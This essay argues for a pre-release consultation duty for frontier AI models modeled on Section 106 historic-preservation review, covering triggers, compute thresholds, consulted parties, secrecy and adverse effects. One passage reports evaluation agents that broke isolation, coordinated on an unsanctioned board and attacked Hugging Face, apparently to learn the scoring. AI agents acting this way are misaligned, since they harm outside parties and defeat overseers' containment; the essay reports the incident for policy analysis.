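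In 2018 the FCC stopped requiring review of most small cells, the compact antennas that carriers put on poles and buildings to make their networks denser. It argued that review of such small equipment cost more than it was worth. The United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma, other Tribes and an environmental group sued.

The court cancelled the exemption in *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had likened small cells to household equipment such as Wi-Fi routers, but had not dealt properly with the hundreds of thousands of cells that carriers expected to install, some on new poles, or with the combined harm they might do. The court let other parts of the order stand, including the FCC's position that companies need not pay the fees some Tribes charged for taking part in reviews.

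The Tribes won on narrow grounds. The court rejected the FCC's reasons for dropping the review but did not decide whether the law required the FCC to treat small cells as undertakings. With a better explanation, the agency might have been able to give up the same power lawfully. A pre-release consultation duty would be fragile if it depended on an agency's choice to keep a power, so Congress would do better to write the trigger into the statute.

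### Nothing to attach to

The company behind the example model trained it with investors' money on its own computers. No agency pays for the March or September release, and no federal official has to approve it, so the company is in roughly the same position as the railroad that demolished Penn Station. Joining the voluntary framework under the June executive order would not change this, because the government's tests do not authorize a release.

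An AI law could tie the review to an existing federal decision related to a model's release, or it could create a new one. The existing decisions worth considering are federal purchases, export licenses and data center permits.

#### Federal purchase or use

Agencies buy a lot of AI, and they must already assess some of it before using it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises the agencies for the president, set out the current rules in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. A model used to draft press releases would not count, but the same model would probably count if an agency used it to help decide who receives disability benefits.

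Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects and its costs. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must then accept the remaining risk. The agency should also seek feedback from the public and the people who will use the system. OMB gave agencies a year to comply. The duty is more than procedural because OMB told agencies to stop using systems that fell short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

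Compliance with the Biden administration's earlier memorandum was discouraging. Agencies' 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, a little over 200 of which affected rights or safety. OMB gave agencies extra time to comply for most of those 200 or so. Outsiders ordinarily cannot sue to enforce an OMB memorandum, so enforcing deadlines is mainly up to OMB.

For model releases, the larger problem is that the duty arises when the government uses a model, not when a developer releases it. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs bought access to the example model in June to check the software in its hospitals. Any assessment would concern those hospitals and come three months after the March release. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, where the government would be most likely to use a model with strong hacking ability.

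Congress could instead bar federal agencies from buying from any developer that had not completed a consultation on all its frontier releases. This would attach the duty to the company and reach the large American developers that want government business. It would miss developers that sell nothing to the government, including most foreign companies that publish weights. A developer could also decide that an early release was worth more than its federal contracts.

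#### An export license

An export license is the closest existing equivalent to a federal license for a model. The Commerce Department can require one before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and in January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

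The brief license requirement for two Anthropic models in June 2026 was more targeted, and Commerce reportedly imposed it through a letter to the company. The department's regulations let it notify a single company that a particular export needs a license, without first writing a general rule. So the government can very quickly require a license for a named model, and a consultation duty could attach to the licensing decision. But a hospital could not rely on being heard if the requirement can begin and end this quickly.

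This trigger also fits the example model badly. In March, American customers would use the model without any export. Foreign customers would send requests to computers in the United States, and Commerce has generally treated such remote use differently from shipping the software abroad. In September, the company would publish the weights, and the export regulations largely exclude technology that is already public. A developer might still need a license for an earlier transfer to a foreign partner, but the public release, which nobody can reverse, could go ahead without one.

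#### Federal permits for data centers

Section 106 already applies to some data centers. If a company needs a Corps permit to fill a wetland, or builds on federal land, the federal agency involved has to consider historic places. Data center construction was part of the argument over the 2026 Act. Barrington points out that the Searchlight Institute's memorandum supporting the bill has a section on connecting data centers to the power grid.

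A permit has the advantage of coming before training, but it comes too early to be of much use, perhaps years before anyone trains a model in the building. The Corps would be deciding about a wetland before the example model existed, and perhaps before the company knew what it would train there. One data center can train many models, and developers can spread one model's training over several sites. A company that built on dry private land might need no federal permit.

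The causal connection is also weak. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency approving a railroad in Utah did not have to study the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the railroad would serve. That case concerned environmental review, but a court would probably be at least as skeptical that a wetland permit obliges the Corps to study a model's hacking ability. Congress would have to require such a study explicitly, and if it were willing to do that, it might as well regulate the release directly.

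#### A new statutory notice or approval

The remaining option is for Congress to create the federal decision. Several of the pending bills would do this in some form by requiring access or a report before release. Requiring only a notice would not be enough to copy Section 106 because, as in the *Sheridan Kalorama* case, an agency that receives a notice and does not respond has not clearly made a decision. The statute would have to require the agency to assess the model and consult on it after receiving the notice, and forbid the release until the agency had finished or a deadline had passed.

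Under merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. They do not need either agency's approval. If the government wants to stop the merger, it has to go to court. An AI statute could impose the same kind of waiting period and require consultation during it. The developer could then release the model whatever the agency had concluded.

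This trigger would cover both of the example model's releases, no matter who paid for the model or bought it. It would be hard to apply to a foreign company that published weights from abroad, because copies would reach American users without the developer filing a notice. It would also probably face constitutional objections that a condition on federal purchases might avoid. But it is the only one of the four triggers tied to the release itself, so a serious version of the duty would need it.

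### Which models should count

Under Section 106, an agency determines early on whether an activity is of a type that could do harm, and an AI law needs a similar filter. The state laws and most of the bills that set a number use 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach it. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do.

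Some leading models already fall below this figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, so the gap will probably widen.

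Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. This complicates enforcement, because an outsider relying on those estimates could have believed that a law covered a model when it did not. A computation threshold therefore needs a duty to report the true figure, even for models some way below the threshold.

Congress could lower the computation threshold, but a lower threshold would cover many harmless models and would only work until algorithms improved again. A test of dangerous abilities is a better filter for release, and both the June executive order and Warner's bill use one. However, someone must run the test before anyone knows whether the law applies. A sensible law would combine the two, using a low computation threshold to decide which developers must run a short standard test and the test result to decide which models need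 consultation. If the example model had taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would fall below a 10²⁶ threshold, but its score on a hacking test would clearly show that it needed consultation.

### Which event should count

The 2004 regulations require an agency to finish the review before it approves funding or issues a license, and to start early enough that it can still consider a broad range of alternatives. During the review, the agency may authorize "nondestructive project planning activities" if they do not rule out ways of reducing the harm. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer keep testing a model and improving its filters during consultation. It should not let the developer sign contracts that promise customers access on a fixed date, because a hospital might ask to change that date.

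The start of training is the earliest possible trigger, and a review at that point could still affect security and the choice of what to build. But there would be little to consult about, because the developer could only forecast the model's abilities. A hospital, for example, could not usefully say how long it would need to fix flaws that no one has found yet.

A more serious weakness of waiting until release is that models can do harm during testing, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in a cybersecurity evaluation when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message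 board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

The break-in happened during testing, so a duty that began at release would not have applied to it. Consultation may not have been the right remedy anyway, because Hugging Face could hardly have commented on an attack that OpenAI had not foreseen, whereas better containment would have helped. The incident is good evidence for safety rules that apply before release, but weaker evidence for consulting outsiders before every evaluation. Requiring developers to consult before testing would also delay the work that reveals a model's dangers.

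Internal deployment is a more promising point for an early notice. By January, the example model's engineers know roughly what it can do and are using it on real systems. The company could file its test results confidentially with the agency at that point, and the agency could begin to work out whom to consult. Full consultation at this stage would be harder to justify, because describing an unreleased model's hacking ability to many outsiders is itself risky.

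The first full consultation should finish before the March interface release, because that is when strangers begin to use the model. It can be fairly short, since the company could still withdraw the model. The separate review before the September weight release should allow more time and examine the evidence more closely. By then the agency would have six months of experience with the interface, though that experience would partly reflect filters that users of the downloaded weights could remove.

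Model updates are the most awkward case because developers make so many. Section 106 has a similar dispute. Schifman and Mackenzie complain that some courts treat carrying out a preservation agreement as a continuing undertaking, which can leave a project open to review indefinitely. Their leading example is SunZia, a power line of more than 500 miles across the Southwest. Federal permitting took about 15 years, and the line began delivering power in April 2026, but a federal court in Arizona was still considering whether to cancel some of its authorizations. A developer would be right to complain if a minor correction to its model could reopen the whole consultation in the same way.

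The opposite rule, under which a model is reviewed only once, would be easy to exploit. A company could release a cautious version and then make it much more dangerous through a series of small updates. The D.C. Circuit's concern about the combined effect of many small cells applies here too. It would be better to compare each update with the last version that went through consultation. A new review would start when the total gain in dangerous ability passed a set amount, or when the developer removed an important safeguard, since turning off a filter can increase the danger without changing the model.

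### Demolishing first

Any rule that requires review before an act gives people a reason to act before the rule applies. A landowner who expects to need a federal permit might knock down an old mill before applying to build on the empty lot. Congress dealt with this in 1992, in what is now 54 U.S.C. 306113. An agency must refuse a permit, license, loan or other assistance to an applicant who intentionally and significantly harmed a historic property to avoid Section 106. The same applies to an applicant who had the legal power to prevent the harm but allowed it for the same purpose. The agency can make an exception if it consults the Advisory Council and decides that the circumstances justify one.

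This part of the preservation law is unusual because it requires a refusal. It can make demolition unprofitable for someone who still needs the permit, though it cannot bring the mill back.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a company that expected a difficult review in September and posted the weights in August. Refusing it a permit would achieve nothing, because the model would already be released. The government could hold up the company's next model, but that would be a veto, which a pure consultation duty does not include. It could also bar the company from federal contracts, but that would have the same gaps as any other rule based on purchasing. A large fine for releasing a model without a completed review would be more direct. The fine should increase with the danger of the model, not only with the number of days in violation, because a developer cannot end the violation by taking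 the weights back.

The 1992 rule also depends on proving intent, which would be difficult for AI. A developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it released a model early because a rival was about to release a similar one. An AI rule should therefore penalize early release whatever the motive, perhaps with an exception for urgent security fixes. It would need to treat a "preview" for thousands of customers as a release, and to cover weights that a developer gives to an affiliate to publish. It should also apply to unreleased models that already exist when the law passes. Otherwise developers would have a strong reason to publish their weights before it took effect.

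## Who would have to be consulted

Once a release triggers a review, the agency must decide who takes part and how much their objections count. Under Section 106, this depends mainly on whether someone has a right to consultation or only a chance to comment. The 2004 regulations define consultation as seeking, discussing and considering other participants' views and, where feasible, seeking agreement with them. An agency must do this with every consulting party. It must also inform the public about the project, give them a chance to comment and consider their comments, but it doesn't have to discuss those comments with anyone.

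### Rights in a Section 106 review

The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation gave the participants these roles in its 2004 regulations:

| Participant | How it gets a place | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding agency | Its own decision triggers the review | Make the findings and the final decision |
| State or tribal preservation officer | The agency must consult the officer | Dispute what is historic and whether the project affects it; sign the agreement |
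| Tribe or Native Hawaiian organization, for places off tribal land | Automatic if it attaches religious and cultural significance to an affected property | Advise on what is there, object to a finding of no harm, join the negotiation |
| Advisory Council | Decides for itself whether to enter | Give opinions that the agency must consider; sign the agreement if it joins |
| Local government | Automatic if it governs the affected area | Object to a finding of no harm, join the negotiation |
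| Applicant for the permit or money | Automatic | The same, and start the talks if the agency authorizes it |
| Others with a demonstrated interest | Ask in writing; the agency decides | Object to a finding of no harm, join the negotiation |
| General public | Open to all | Receive information and comment |

The difference between consulting and commenting matters most when an agency proposes to find that a project would do no harm. Any consulting party then has 30 days to object in writing and give reasons. The agency must either try to settle the disagreement with the objector or send it to the Council, and if it rejects the Council's opinion, it must explain why in writing. A public comment does not trigger any of these duties.

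Consulting parties do not all have the same power. When an agency finds that a project would not affect any historic property, only the preservation officer or the Council can force it to reconsider. The agency may proceed even if a neighborhood society complains.

If a preservation officer doesn't answer within 30 days, the agency can go to the next step, and it need not reopen its findings if the officer replies later. The October 2026 version of the amendments would have applied much the same rule to Tribes, so it was less new than Barrington's criticism might suggest, but 30 days can be very short for a government. The National Association of Tribal Historic Preservation Officers (NATHPO) points out in *Proposed Section 106 Regulations* (2026) that one reply may need work from the preservation office, lawyers, cultural authorities and the tribal council. Levin reported in *To tribal historians,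 consultation is more than checking a box* (2026) that one specialist at the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians gets 20 to 30 requests for consultation every day.

### What counts as consulting

Two court cases show how an agency can contact a lot of people and still fail to consult them.

*Pueblo of Sandia v. United States* (1995) concerned a Forest Service plan to rebuild a road through Las Huertas Canyon, near Albuquerque. The Service wrote to the Pueblo and other Tribes asking them to identify traditional cultural properties in the canyon, with maps and documentation, and it spoke at meetings. Nobody supplied that level of detail. The Service concluded that the canyon held no such properties, and the state preservation officer agreed.

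But the Service already had a statement from a Pueblo elder and a report from an anthropologist, both describing ceremonies and plant gathering in the canyon. It withheld this evidence from the preservation officer until after the officer had agreed. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that merely asking for information was not necessarily a reasonable effort. It found that the Service should have investigated further because of what it knew, and had failed to act in good faith by withholding the evidence. The court reversed a ruling in the Service's favor and sent the case back.

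*Quechan Tribe v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a solar plant planned for more than 6,000 acres of federal desert in Southern California, where surveys had found hundreds of cultural sites. The Bureau of Land Management, which approved the plant, gave the court a long list of letters, meetings and other contacts. The judge did not find the length of the list persuasive, because many of the contacts were with other Tribes and inviting the Quechan to public meetings did not amount to consulting their government. The Tribe should have had adequate information, enough time and direct talks before the approval. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the project while the case continued. The developer never built the plant as planned, though it was also having trouble raising money.

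Suppose the agency reviewing the example model emails a form to every hospital in February, asking whether the model would harm them. Few reply, and the agency records that hospitals have no concerns. Under the reasoning in *Pueblo of Sandia*, this would be inadequate, especially if the agency's own tests had shown the model breaking into hospital software. A hospital could rely less on *Quechan*, because that decision depended partly on the Tribe's status as a government. An AI statute would have to specify what information and how much time each party gets.

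The Institute for Progress reasonably complains that some consulted parties withhold specific objections during the review and first raise them in court. It wants Congress to bar such late objections, except where confidentiality limited what a party could disclose, or where the agency made no good-faith effort or already had the information. The Pueblo would probably have qualified for an exception, but a hospital that received the test results in February, said nothing and sued in April probably would not.

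It is unclear how much of *Pueblo of Sandia* still applies under the 2026 Act. If the enacted text keeps the October bill's "may consult" wording, letters like the Forest Service's might now be enough when an agency identifies historic places. According to Barrington, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had already found that Tribes mainly complained that agencies consulted too late and did not consider what they heard.

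The text may also change again. On the day President Trump signed the Act, the House was considering technical changes that the Senate had already passed. The National Congress of American Indians said these changes would leave the main problems in place and that Tribes had no part in drafting them (NCAI 2026).

### Filling the roles for a model

A Section 106 review is the responsibility of an official who can approve the project and commit the agency to conditions. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, is the obvious choice to run an AI review, but it has no such authority. Congress would probably have to make the commerce secretary responsible for the review and let CAISI conduct it.

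The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, but that doesn't necessarily disqualify it from running the review. Under Section 106, a highway agency reviews its own projects even though it wants to build them, and the preservation officer is there to push back. An AI review would need someone in the same role, which the pending bills mostly don't provide for.

For the example model, the best candidate is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps hospitals, utilities and others defend their networks. CISA should see the test results and be able to object to a finding of no serious harm and get a written answer. It would be less independent than a state preservation officer, whom a governor appoints, because CISA and Commerce both answer to the president.

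The NSA has more hacking expertise and already helps run the government's classified tests. But it also exploits software flaws for intelligence, and the government has a standing process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The NSA should therefore advise on what the model can do, and someone else should represent the hospitals.

The right objector would depend on the danger. The Department of Health and Human Services would be a better choice than CISA for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and the Energy Department might take the lead on threats to the power grid. Congress could name a default objector for each kind of danger and let the agencies agree on a lead when a model posed several.

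States are harder to include. A state preservation officer has a role because a project is in that state, but a model release reaches every state. When a project crosses state borders, the 2004 regulations let the officers involved choose one officer to act for all of them. States could do the same for a model, perhaps choosing an official from California or New York, whose laws already cover frontier developers. A state with no AI law might reasonably object to being represented by California.

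Independent evaluators such as METR resemble the archaeologists an agency hires to survey a site. They supply evidence but do not represent the people at risk. Under the regulations, agencies may use contractors, subject to conflict-of-interest laws, but remain responsible for the findings. An AI law should adopt the same rules, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator can also limit the evaluator's time and access.

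The operators of critical infrastructure have the strongest claim to be consulting parties. But the United States has about 6,000 hospitals alone, and an agency cannot negotiate with each of them. The agency could start with Health-ISAC, an association whose members share warnings about cyberattacks. Members pay dues, so the small hospitals with the weakest defenses may not belong. The agency should reserve some places in the consultation for those hospitals.

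The agency also needs to hear from the developer's engineers, who have used the example model since January and may have seen failures that the company left out of its report. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Engineers would probably say more through a confidential channel to the agency than in a meeting with their employer. People who might lose work to the model should be consulted only if Congress counts lost jobs as a harm.

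Patients could comment as members of the public, and a patients' organization could ask to be a consulting party. A rival developer hoping to delay the release could ask too. The agency would need some power to refuse such requests, as it has under Section 106, but it should have to give its reasons.

### Who could take the place of Tribes

Under Section 106, tribes have a stronger position than a historical society because they are governments and often know things nobody else does. The groups that might be consulted about an AI release tend to have only one of these qualities.

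NATHPO argues that the timing of tribal knowledge matters as much as its content. A Tribe may be the only source of evidence for a place's existence, significance and boundaries. If the agency settles these points before asking, there may be nothing left to consult about. *National Congress of American Indians urges tribes to advocate against proposed changes* (Bartoo-Smith, 2026) quotes one speaker's example, "a spring that is still prayed at". An archaeologist could survey that spring and find nothing. The 2004 regulations address this by requiring agencies to acknowledge Tribes' special expertise while they decide whether a place qualifies for protection. According to NATHPO, the Advisory Council's July 2026 draft rule would remove or weaken much of this language.

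Hospital technicians may also know about risks that an agency would overlook. A scanner may run on software that its maker stopped updating years ago, and perhaps only the technician knows that the scanner is still connected to the network. An agency that lists the exposed systems before talking to hospitals will miss that scanner. So the agency should consult hospitals while it is still working out who could be harmed.

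The comparison is weaker in other respects. Many hospitals use the same equipment, so if one does not reply, another can often supply the same information, but another Tribe may not be able to explain what the spring means. A Tribe can also usually see from a map what a proposed road would do, whereas a hospital knows very little about the model. Consulting hospitals would be mostly useless unless the agency first told them a fair amount about the model's abilities.

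Federal agencies deal with Tribes as sovereign governments, with treaties and a legal duty to protect tribal interests behind that relationship. No hospital has a comparable status. If builders unexpectedly find a historic property on tribal land, the 2004 regulations in some circumstances require the agency to get the Tribe's agreement on what to do next. NATHPO reports that the July draft would require only consultation. However, Johansson reports that the 2026 Act gave Tribes more authority over leasing their own land.

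States are sovereign, but Congress can override their AI laws, and states don't have special knowledge of most systems at risk. Foreign governments are sovereign too, and their citizens would be exposed once anyone could download a model's weights. A US statute could invite allied governments to comment, but Congress seems unlikely to give them a right to be consulted about an American company's product.

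Tribes have a good claim to take part in an AI review. Many run clinics, utilities and police departments that hackers could attack. Executive Order 13175 also calls for consultation with tribal governments on federal policies that substantially and directly affect them. Congress should probably give tribes their own place in the review and hospitals a separate right to consultation based on exposure and knowledge, because the two claims differ.

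### Secrets on both sides

Section 106 reviews already involve confidential information. Under 54 U.S.C. 307103, an agency must withhold information about a historic property's location, character or ownership from the public if disclosure could seriously invade someone's privacy, endanger the property or interfere with religious use of the site. A published map of a burial ground, for example, would help looters. The interior secretary helps decide who may still see the withheld information.

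The protection covers only historic properties, so a Tribe may have to describe a place to show that it qualifies before the protection applies. NATHPO argues that a Tribe should not have to reveal restricted information to prove that a place matters, and that a blank space in an agency's database does not show that nothing is there.

A similar rule would work well for hospitals, whose lists of unpatched machines would be very useful to criminals. The developer's secrets are a bigger problem. The Tribe in a Section 106 review often holds the most sensitive information and can choose how much to reveal, but in a model review the developer holds most of it, and the people with a right to be consulted need to see it.

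Some of that information, such as how the company trained the model, is commercially valuable, and hospitals don't need it. They need to know which products the model can break into and how quickly, how well its filters work, and when the company plans to release it. Parts of this are dangerous to share, because a detailed description of a new attack can be enough to carry it out.

A closed review would include only the developer and federal agencies. It would be fast and have the lowest risk of leaks. But officials would hear mainly from the company and, like the Forest Service in *Pueblo of Sandia*, would hold evidence that outsiders could not use to challenge their findings.

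A fully public review could help attackers by publishing test results before hospitals had fixed anything, and its docket would be easy to flood. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. AI has since made it much easier to write fake comments that do not look alike.

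A tiered review seems best for the example model. CISA, the affected software makers and a few hospital security staff would see the details of the attacks. A wider group of operators and state officials would get a confidential summary of the affected products and the proposed safeguards. The public could read and comment on a general account of the model's abilities, the planned dates and the agency's reasons. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authorization, but participants outside the government would have to sign confidentiality agreements.

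This arrangement would give the agency a lot of power over who learns what. To limit that power, the agency should have to tell participants what kinds of information it is withholding and why, and the secrecy should expire. Security researchers already use similar time limits. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The agency could release its findings on each flaw once a fix was widely available, with an exception for flaws that nobody can fix.

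### What participation has changed in AI

There is little evidence from AI projects, and most of it concerns how systems are designed, not whether or when they are released. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that teams mostly asked people for their views on limited parts of a system and rarely let them make the central decisions.

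Commercial labs did no better. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin, Strait and colleagues, 2023) draws on 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts. The interviewees generally thought participation was good for society, but described it as expensive, scattered around their companies and hard to do without a specific use in mind. Participation gave the people involved no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs. The sample is small and the labs have changed a lot since then, but their incentives probably haven't changed much. A legal duty could at least make participation less dependent on a company's enthusiasm.

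Participation can change a model when the question is narrow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behavior, then trained a model on the results. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on language and math. The participants had something definite to vote on, and the researchers had committed to using the answers, but a consultation before release would not guarantee either condition.

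This is harder for frontier models because they have so many uses. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), by Suresh, Tseng, Young and colleagues, argues that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every possible use, but have more influence over its use in a particular field. For a release review, this suggests asking hospitals about hospital networks rather than about AI in general. Hospital staff can say whether four more weeks would let them install the fixes, and the developer can respond by moving the March date.

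The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, designed a similar process in *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022). Companies that wanted access to a proposed national collection of medical images would first write an assessment of their project's possible harms and discuss it with a panel of patients. A committee would consider the result before deciding whether to grant access. The report only describes a design, so it doesn't show how often patients would change a project. But as under Section 106, the discussion would feed into a decision that had not yet been made. In that respect, the design is closer to a pre-release consultation duty than most participatory AI projects are.

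Someone also has to pay the participants. A rural hospital with one network technician cannot spare that person for a month of meetings. The Coalition of Large Tribes' *Permitting Reform Discussion Paper* (2026) proposed voluntary company contributions to a Treasury-run fund for tribal preservation offices, with the federal government adding at least 10 percent. An AI version should probably require contributions, since a developer has little reason to pay people who might ask it to delay a release. Routing the money through the Treasury would keep the developer from choosing which hospitals could afford to object.

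## What would count as an adverse effect

The parties consulted in a Section 106 review argue over whether a project would have an adverse effect, because only that finding leads to negotiation. An AI law would need an equivalent finding, which is probably the hardest part of the procedure to copy.

### How an agency finds harm to a historic place

Suppose a state wants federal money to replace a narrow river bridge with a wide one. A brick textile mill from the 1880s stands on one bank.

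The agency first draws the area of potential effects. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation's 2004 regulations define this as the area where the project could directly or indirectly change the character or use of historic properties, "if any such properties exist", so the agency draws the boundary before it knows everything inside. One project can have several boundaries. Construction might shake the ground within 200 feet of the bridge, while people could see the new bridge from half a mile away. Schifman and Mackenzie note that a federal appeals court accepted this kind of variable area in *Valley Community Preservation Commission v. Mineta* (2004).

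The agency then looks for historic properties inside the area, using archives, interviews and field surveys. The mill qualifies if it meets the criteria for the National Register. Broadly, it must have a link to important events or people, be a good example of a type of design, or be a source of information about the past. It must also have kept enough of its original character. If the agency and the preservation officer disagree about whether the mill qualifies, the Interior Department makes a binding decision. The agency makes the final decision on whether the bridge would harm the mill.

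Only then does the agency ask about harm. An adverse effect is a change to the features that qualify the mill for the Register, if the change would diminish its integrity in any of seven respects:

- Location: the state moves the mill to make room for the bridge.
- Design: it demolishes one wing.
- Setting: it runs a ramp across the mill yard.
- Materials: it replaces the old brick with concrete.
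- Workmanship: it replaces hand-carved trim with factory-made parts.
- Feeling: traffic noise leaves little sense of a 19th-century mill town.
- Association: the changes break the visible link between the mill and the river that powered it.

Feeling and association are harder to judge than location, but the agency still has to connect them to the features that made the mill eligible.

The regulations' examples of adverse effects include neglect, noise and unsuitable repairs as well as demolition. They also include the sale of a historic property out of federal ownership without enforceable restrictions to protect it. The sale itself doesn't change the property, but the government loses the power to protect it, much as a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights.

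Effects can also be indirect or cumulative. If a new road might bring looters to a remote burial ground, the looting counts as an effect of the road if it is reasonably foreseeable. Each new warehouse next to the mill might do little harm, but by the tenth the mill's setting might be unrecognizable. In *National Parks Conservation Association v. Semonite* (2019), the D.C. Circuit interpreted the word "directly" in a stricter rule for National Historic Landmarks. It held that the word refers to causation, not physical contact, so a power line across the James River in Virginia could directly affect a landmark without touching it.

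The agency can make one of three findings. "No historic properties affected" means that the area has no historic properties or that the project would not change them. "No adverse effect" means that the project would change a historic property without diminishing it. The agency can sometimes reach this finding by attaching conditions, such as letting the preservation officer review the plans for the ramp. If the state later abandons those plans, the agency has to reopen consultation. A finding of "adverse effect" leads to negotiation. Barrington says that there are 120,000 reviews a year and that 98% end with no adverse effect, which would leave about 2,400 to negotiate.

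The test works fairly well because it concerns a change to an identified thing with recorded qualities. People who disagree about the bridge can go and look at the mill without having to agree on how much damage bridges in general may do.

The adverse-effect test works less well when people disagree about what the historic property is. In the SunZia litigation, the plaintiffs say the Bureau of Land Management should have decided whether the whole San Pedro Valley was eligible for the Register, not just the archaeological sites in it. Agencies have also treated Nantucket Sound, which covers 500 to 600 square miles, as a single historic property, so almost anything built there would change the property somehow. Schifman and Mackenzie want the parties to name the specific features that make such a place eligible, and to count only material damage to those features. This seems sensible even for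 someone who wants a strong review, though it is harder on Tribes with good reasons to keep some features secret.

### Harm without a bulldozer

The 2026 Act narrowed this test, but it is not yet clear by how much. The National Trust for Historic Preservation said the version that passed the Senate would ignore harm that "doesn't involve a bulldozer", such as constant noise near a sacred site. The Advisory Council had already proposed a narrower test in its July draft rule, which would limit the area of potential effects to "direct material" alterations and remove the language on indirect effects, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

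There is a reasonable case for narrowing the test. The Council had listed confusion over indirect and cumulative effects among the problems with its rules. Schifman and Mackenzie argue that agencies end up studying consequences far removed from their decisions. Schifman and Mackenzie would count only effects that the federal decision directly and proximately causes, and leave out cumulative effects.

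The same change in an AI law would defeat most of the review's purpose, because nearly all the serious harm from a model release involves someone else's choice. A criminal who uses the example model to shut down a hospital's network is like the looter on the new road. Under a test limited to direct or physical effects, the release would probably count as harmless. A pre-release consultation duty should therefore copy the 2004 wording on this point and cover reasonably foreseeable harm, including deliberate misuse by others.

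### No register, no boundary and no baseline

Nobody keeps a register of the things a model release might damage. The closest thing is probably a list of 55 "national critical functions" that CISA published in 2019, which includes medical care, water supply and electricity distribution. But the list only names the functions. A preservation officer with an equivalent list would know that mills matter, but not which mills or what about them was worth preserving.

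An agency could write fuller entries. For hospitals, it could record how long they take to install a security fix, how long they can treat emergency patients without a network, and how quickly they can restore their records. Suppose a typical small hospital needs 60 days to install a fix, and criminals need 90 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. The hospital finishes a month ahead. If the example model cuts the criminals' time to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 55 days. This is a change to an identified thing with a recorded quality, and the hospital and the developer could dispute each number.

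Entries like this would be expensive to compile and would soon go out of date. Some interests, such as the public's ability to trust what it reads, might never fit the format. The agency would also have to look for harms not on its list, as agencies already do for historic places not on the Register.

The second gap is the boundary, because a model's effects, unlike a bridge's, mostly don't fade with distance. After September, anyone with enough computing power could run the example model anywhere. The agency could instead define the area by kind of effect. If tests show that the model can break into a particular hospital records system, the area would be every organization that runs that system. Each danger could have its own area, like the separate boundaries for vibration and views. But the agency would find only the organizations exposed to attacks it had thought to test, so it should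 start with a wide area and narrow it as evidence comes in.

Choosing the baseline is even harder, because several new AI models might come out during a review of a few weeks, while the mill will probably look much the same at the end of its review. The agency could compare the example model with a world without AI, with the models available today, or with the models that rivals will probably release by next year. The same test results could show a huge effect under the first comparison and almost none under the last. Congress should set the baseline in the statute, because otherwise the choice would determine the outcome of many cases without anyone openly defending it.

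### Four ways to define the harm

#### Dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, rated a model "High" in cybersecurity if it could automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

Test results would settle this finding. Evaluators could give the model software with undisclosed flaws, count how many it exploits without help, and compare its time and cost with those of skilled people. A developer can run this test before release, and two laboratories running it should get similar results.

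But the ability to attack software is not itself harm, and defenders need much the same ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. A test of ability alone also gives the same result for the example model in March, when it has filters and the company can withdraw it, as in September, when neither is true. The test works for choosing which models to review, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular release does damage.

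#### Catastrophic harm

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models.

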